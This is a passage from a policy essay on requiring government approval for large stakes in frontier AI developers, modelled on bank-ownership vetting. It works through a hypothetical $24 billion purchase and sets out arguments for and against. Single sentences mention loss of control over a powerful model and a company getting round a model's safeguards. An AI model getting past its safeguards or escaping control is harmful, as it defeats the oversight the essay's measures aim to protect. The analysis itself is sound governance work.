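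In one version of Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, the rules would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. If a company split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit, officials could apply bank regulators' common-control tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't settle what the companies would have to do. Their examples range from publishing information about risks, to appointing a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to oversight as strict as a nuclear plant's, with security clearances for staff. They don't discuss vetting owners, though their approach would allow it.

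Ball had also proposed a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers, which would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. A certifier could require owners to pass a fitness test, but a founder who expected to fail could choose a more lenient certifier or stay out of the system.

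Supervising AI developers would make it easier to vet their owners, but it might also make vetting less necessary, because officials who watched a developer closely might need to know less about its shareholders. Maurer and Haber's history of Mexican banking supports this argument.

### Anna Keller buys 12% of an AI developer

Suppose Congress requires approval before anyone acquires 10% of the votes in a large AI developer. Keller wants to buy 12% of a listed developer worth $200 billion, where each share has one vote. The stake costs $24 billion. She has $6 billion and borrows the rest from an American cloud company that sells the developer its computing power. In return, the cloud company gets an option to buy her shares at a fixed price.

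Her notice could follow the American banking form and give her personal history, the source of the money and the terms of the loan. The supervisor would also need to know about any stakes in rival developers, any public office she holds, and any promise of access to the developer's models.

Officials would run the usual checks on the buyer's fingerprints, trace the $6 billion to the business that earned it, and read the loan contract. They would learn little about her character, since the most dangerous traits rarely leave a record. The contract would be more useful. The FDIC treats an option on a bank's shares as if the holder had already bought them, and under that approach the cloud company's option would mean that it needed approval too.

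Some of the financial criteria would carry over unchanged, while others would need rewriting:

| Criterion in finance | Use for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Integrity | Carries over, since fraud and lying to officials matter just as much |
| Source of money and true ownership | Carries over, and matters more because few people can pay for such a stake alone |
| Money laundering | Carries over |
| Plans for the firm | Carries over, with questions about safety staff, release decisions and who can use unreleased models |
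| Competence | Needs rewriting, because knowledge of banking would have to become knowledge of the developer's risks |
| Buyer's finances | Needs rewriting, because the worry is less a rescue than debts that give her a reason to rush releases |
| Firm's soundness after the purchase | Needs rewriting as whether the developer will keep to its published safety rules |
| Dealings with the owner's other companies | Needs rewriting to cover access to models, weights and computing power |
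| Risk to the deposit insurance fund | Has no equivalent |

The rule on dealings with the owner's other companies would need the most thought. Greg Lindberg took money out of his insurers, but an AI developer's owner might want early use of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money in financial markets. An owner could do the same through a private fund, and the developer's accounts might show no loss. A rule equivalent to a cap on affiliated investments would give the owner's other companies access to a model no earlier than ordinary customers, and on the same terms.

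The supervisor could reasonably object to Keller's loan but would struggle to object to anything else. It might approve her on condition that she found a lender with no business ties to the developer and gave up any private access to the developer's models. If she could not replace the loan, she could still use her own $6 billion to buy a 3% stake, which would need no approval.

The law would also have to settle what happens if the supervisor misses its deadline. De Mooy suggests that if a model's review isn't finished in time, the developer should be free to release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons. Buyers of American banks already have a similar rule. For AI owners, legislators might prefer the insurance rule, under which the buyer must wait for a decision, because delaying a share purchase costs money but seldom endangers anyone. Courts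 would then need the power to order a prompt decision.

### The case for vetting AI owners

Few people and companies would need vetting, and they hold a great deal of power. Only ten holders have at least 10% of the capital or votes at any of the five American developers in the previous section. European supervisors, by contrast, received 839 complete applications in two years. A supervisor of AI owners could spend months on each case and interview far more people than a bank regulator does.

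The harm might also be irreversible. When a bank fails, an insurance fund can repay depositors, and a court can order an owner like Lindberg to pay restitution. Neither remedy would help much after an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over a powerful model. Emergency orders against a model come too late if its developer has already used it in secret or let someone copy it. Vetting a buyer before the purchase is one of the few measures that take effect before an owner can give any instructions.

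In the earlier example, whether to refuse all 56 flagged buyers depended on how much harm an unfit owner would do. If that harm could be catastrophic, the same calculation could justify refusing almost anyone on the slightest suspicion, so a workable test would still need a minimum standard of evidence.

Supporters can also argue that a controlling owner can undo other safeguards, because managers, safety committees and published policies all depend on a board whose members the owner can usually replace. The attorneys general seem to have had this in mind when they required OpenAI's foundation to keep its power over the board.

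### The case against

The most serious objection is that governments would abuse the test. Sexton writes that the June directive against Anthropic was issued without a systematic evaluation, and asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish the company after its relationship with the Department of War broke down. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials. The *Wall Street Journal*, which Sexton cites, traced the crackdown to talks between officials and the chief executive of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. If an administration could also judge owners, it could block a political opponent's investment or approve an ally's without proper scrutiny. The World Liberty approval had already raised this concern.

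Officials' judgement of a person's character is much harder to disprove than their judgement of a model, which an independent expert can test again. A body like FINRA would keep such decisions further from the White House. But its board would probably include representatives of the leading labs, who would be judging investors in their competitors.

Vague standards would make abuse easier. Bank regulators have had decades of cases and guidelines to work out what "integrity" means, and people still dispute it. When the SEC approved tighter FINRA rules for people with past misconduct, Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented, arguing that the decision gave too little weight to due process and the right to earn a living. AI regulators would start without decades of cases to draw on. De Mooy wants reviews of models to have protections including published criteria, time limits, written reasons and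 a right of appeal. Reviews of people would need them at least as much.

Developers or their investors might also move abroad. Hassabis would apply rules to all models in the American market, whatever their country of origin, and New York's law works similarly. A company that needed American customers would gain little by leaving. The approach is weaker against a foreign developer that publishes its model weights for anyone to download and has no American business to restrict. Even if developers stayed, investors who disliked the questions might put their money elsewhere, as the Bank Policy Institute warned when the FDIC proposed more reviews of bank shareholders.

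A test triggered by purchases would also miss the founders who already control these companies, just as the ECB's review could not cover Silvio Berlusconi's old stake. It might strengthen them, because anyone buying shares to challenge a founder would face a review that the founder had never passed. Legislators could avoid this by requiring every developer to obtain a licence and checking its existing owners at the same time. They would then need a remedy for a founder who failed.

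Suspending votes would shift power to the other shareholders, as at Mediolanum, but the effect would be much larger at a company like SpaceX. If officials suspended Musk's votes, the holders of the remaining 17.6% would decide everything. A shareholder with 2% of the total would then have more than 11% of the votes that counted, and might need vetting too. A forced sale would put a very large stake on the market, and every large buyer would need approval.

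### Naming the responsible managers

Britain's practice of making senior managers accountable for specific parts of a firm would be easier to copy than tests for owners, because officials would not need power over owners' votes or a theory of what makes an owner dangerous. A law could require each large developer to name the executives who approve releases, protect the model weights and report safety incidents. If the developer broke its own published safety rules, officials could examine whether the executive in charge had taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

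Some parts of a fitness test already exist. The New York law, published by the New York State Senate, requires a developer to name a first, second and third point of contact, but only to handle official inquiries. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a safety framework and describe the internal governance that ensures they follow it. Legislators could also require developers to name the person responsible for each part of this work. Ball and Ramakrishnan's chief risk officer would fit this system, as would the vetting of key personnel that Hassabis recommends.

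Making named executives responsible would also cover some founders without affecting their shareholdings. Musk and Zuckerberg run the companies they control, so they would have duties as executives regardless of when they acquired their stakes. Page and Brin control Alphabet, but neither is its chief executive. To cover them, American legislators would have to adopt the British rule that an owner who directs the business needs approval as a manager.

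A controlling owner could still replace an executive who refused to release an unsafe model, much as Lindberg tried to have an uncooperative official moved. But the developer would have to name a successor, and if the law required approval for the post, officials could question both the candidate and the former executive before the successor started work.
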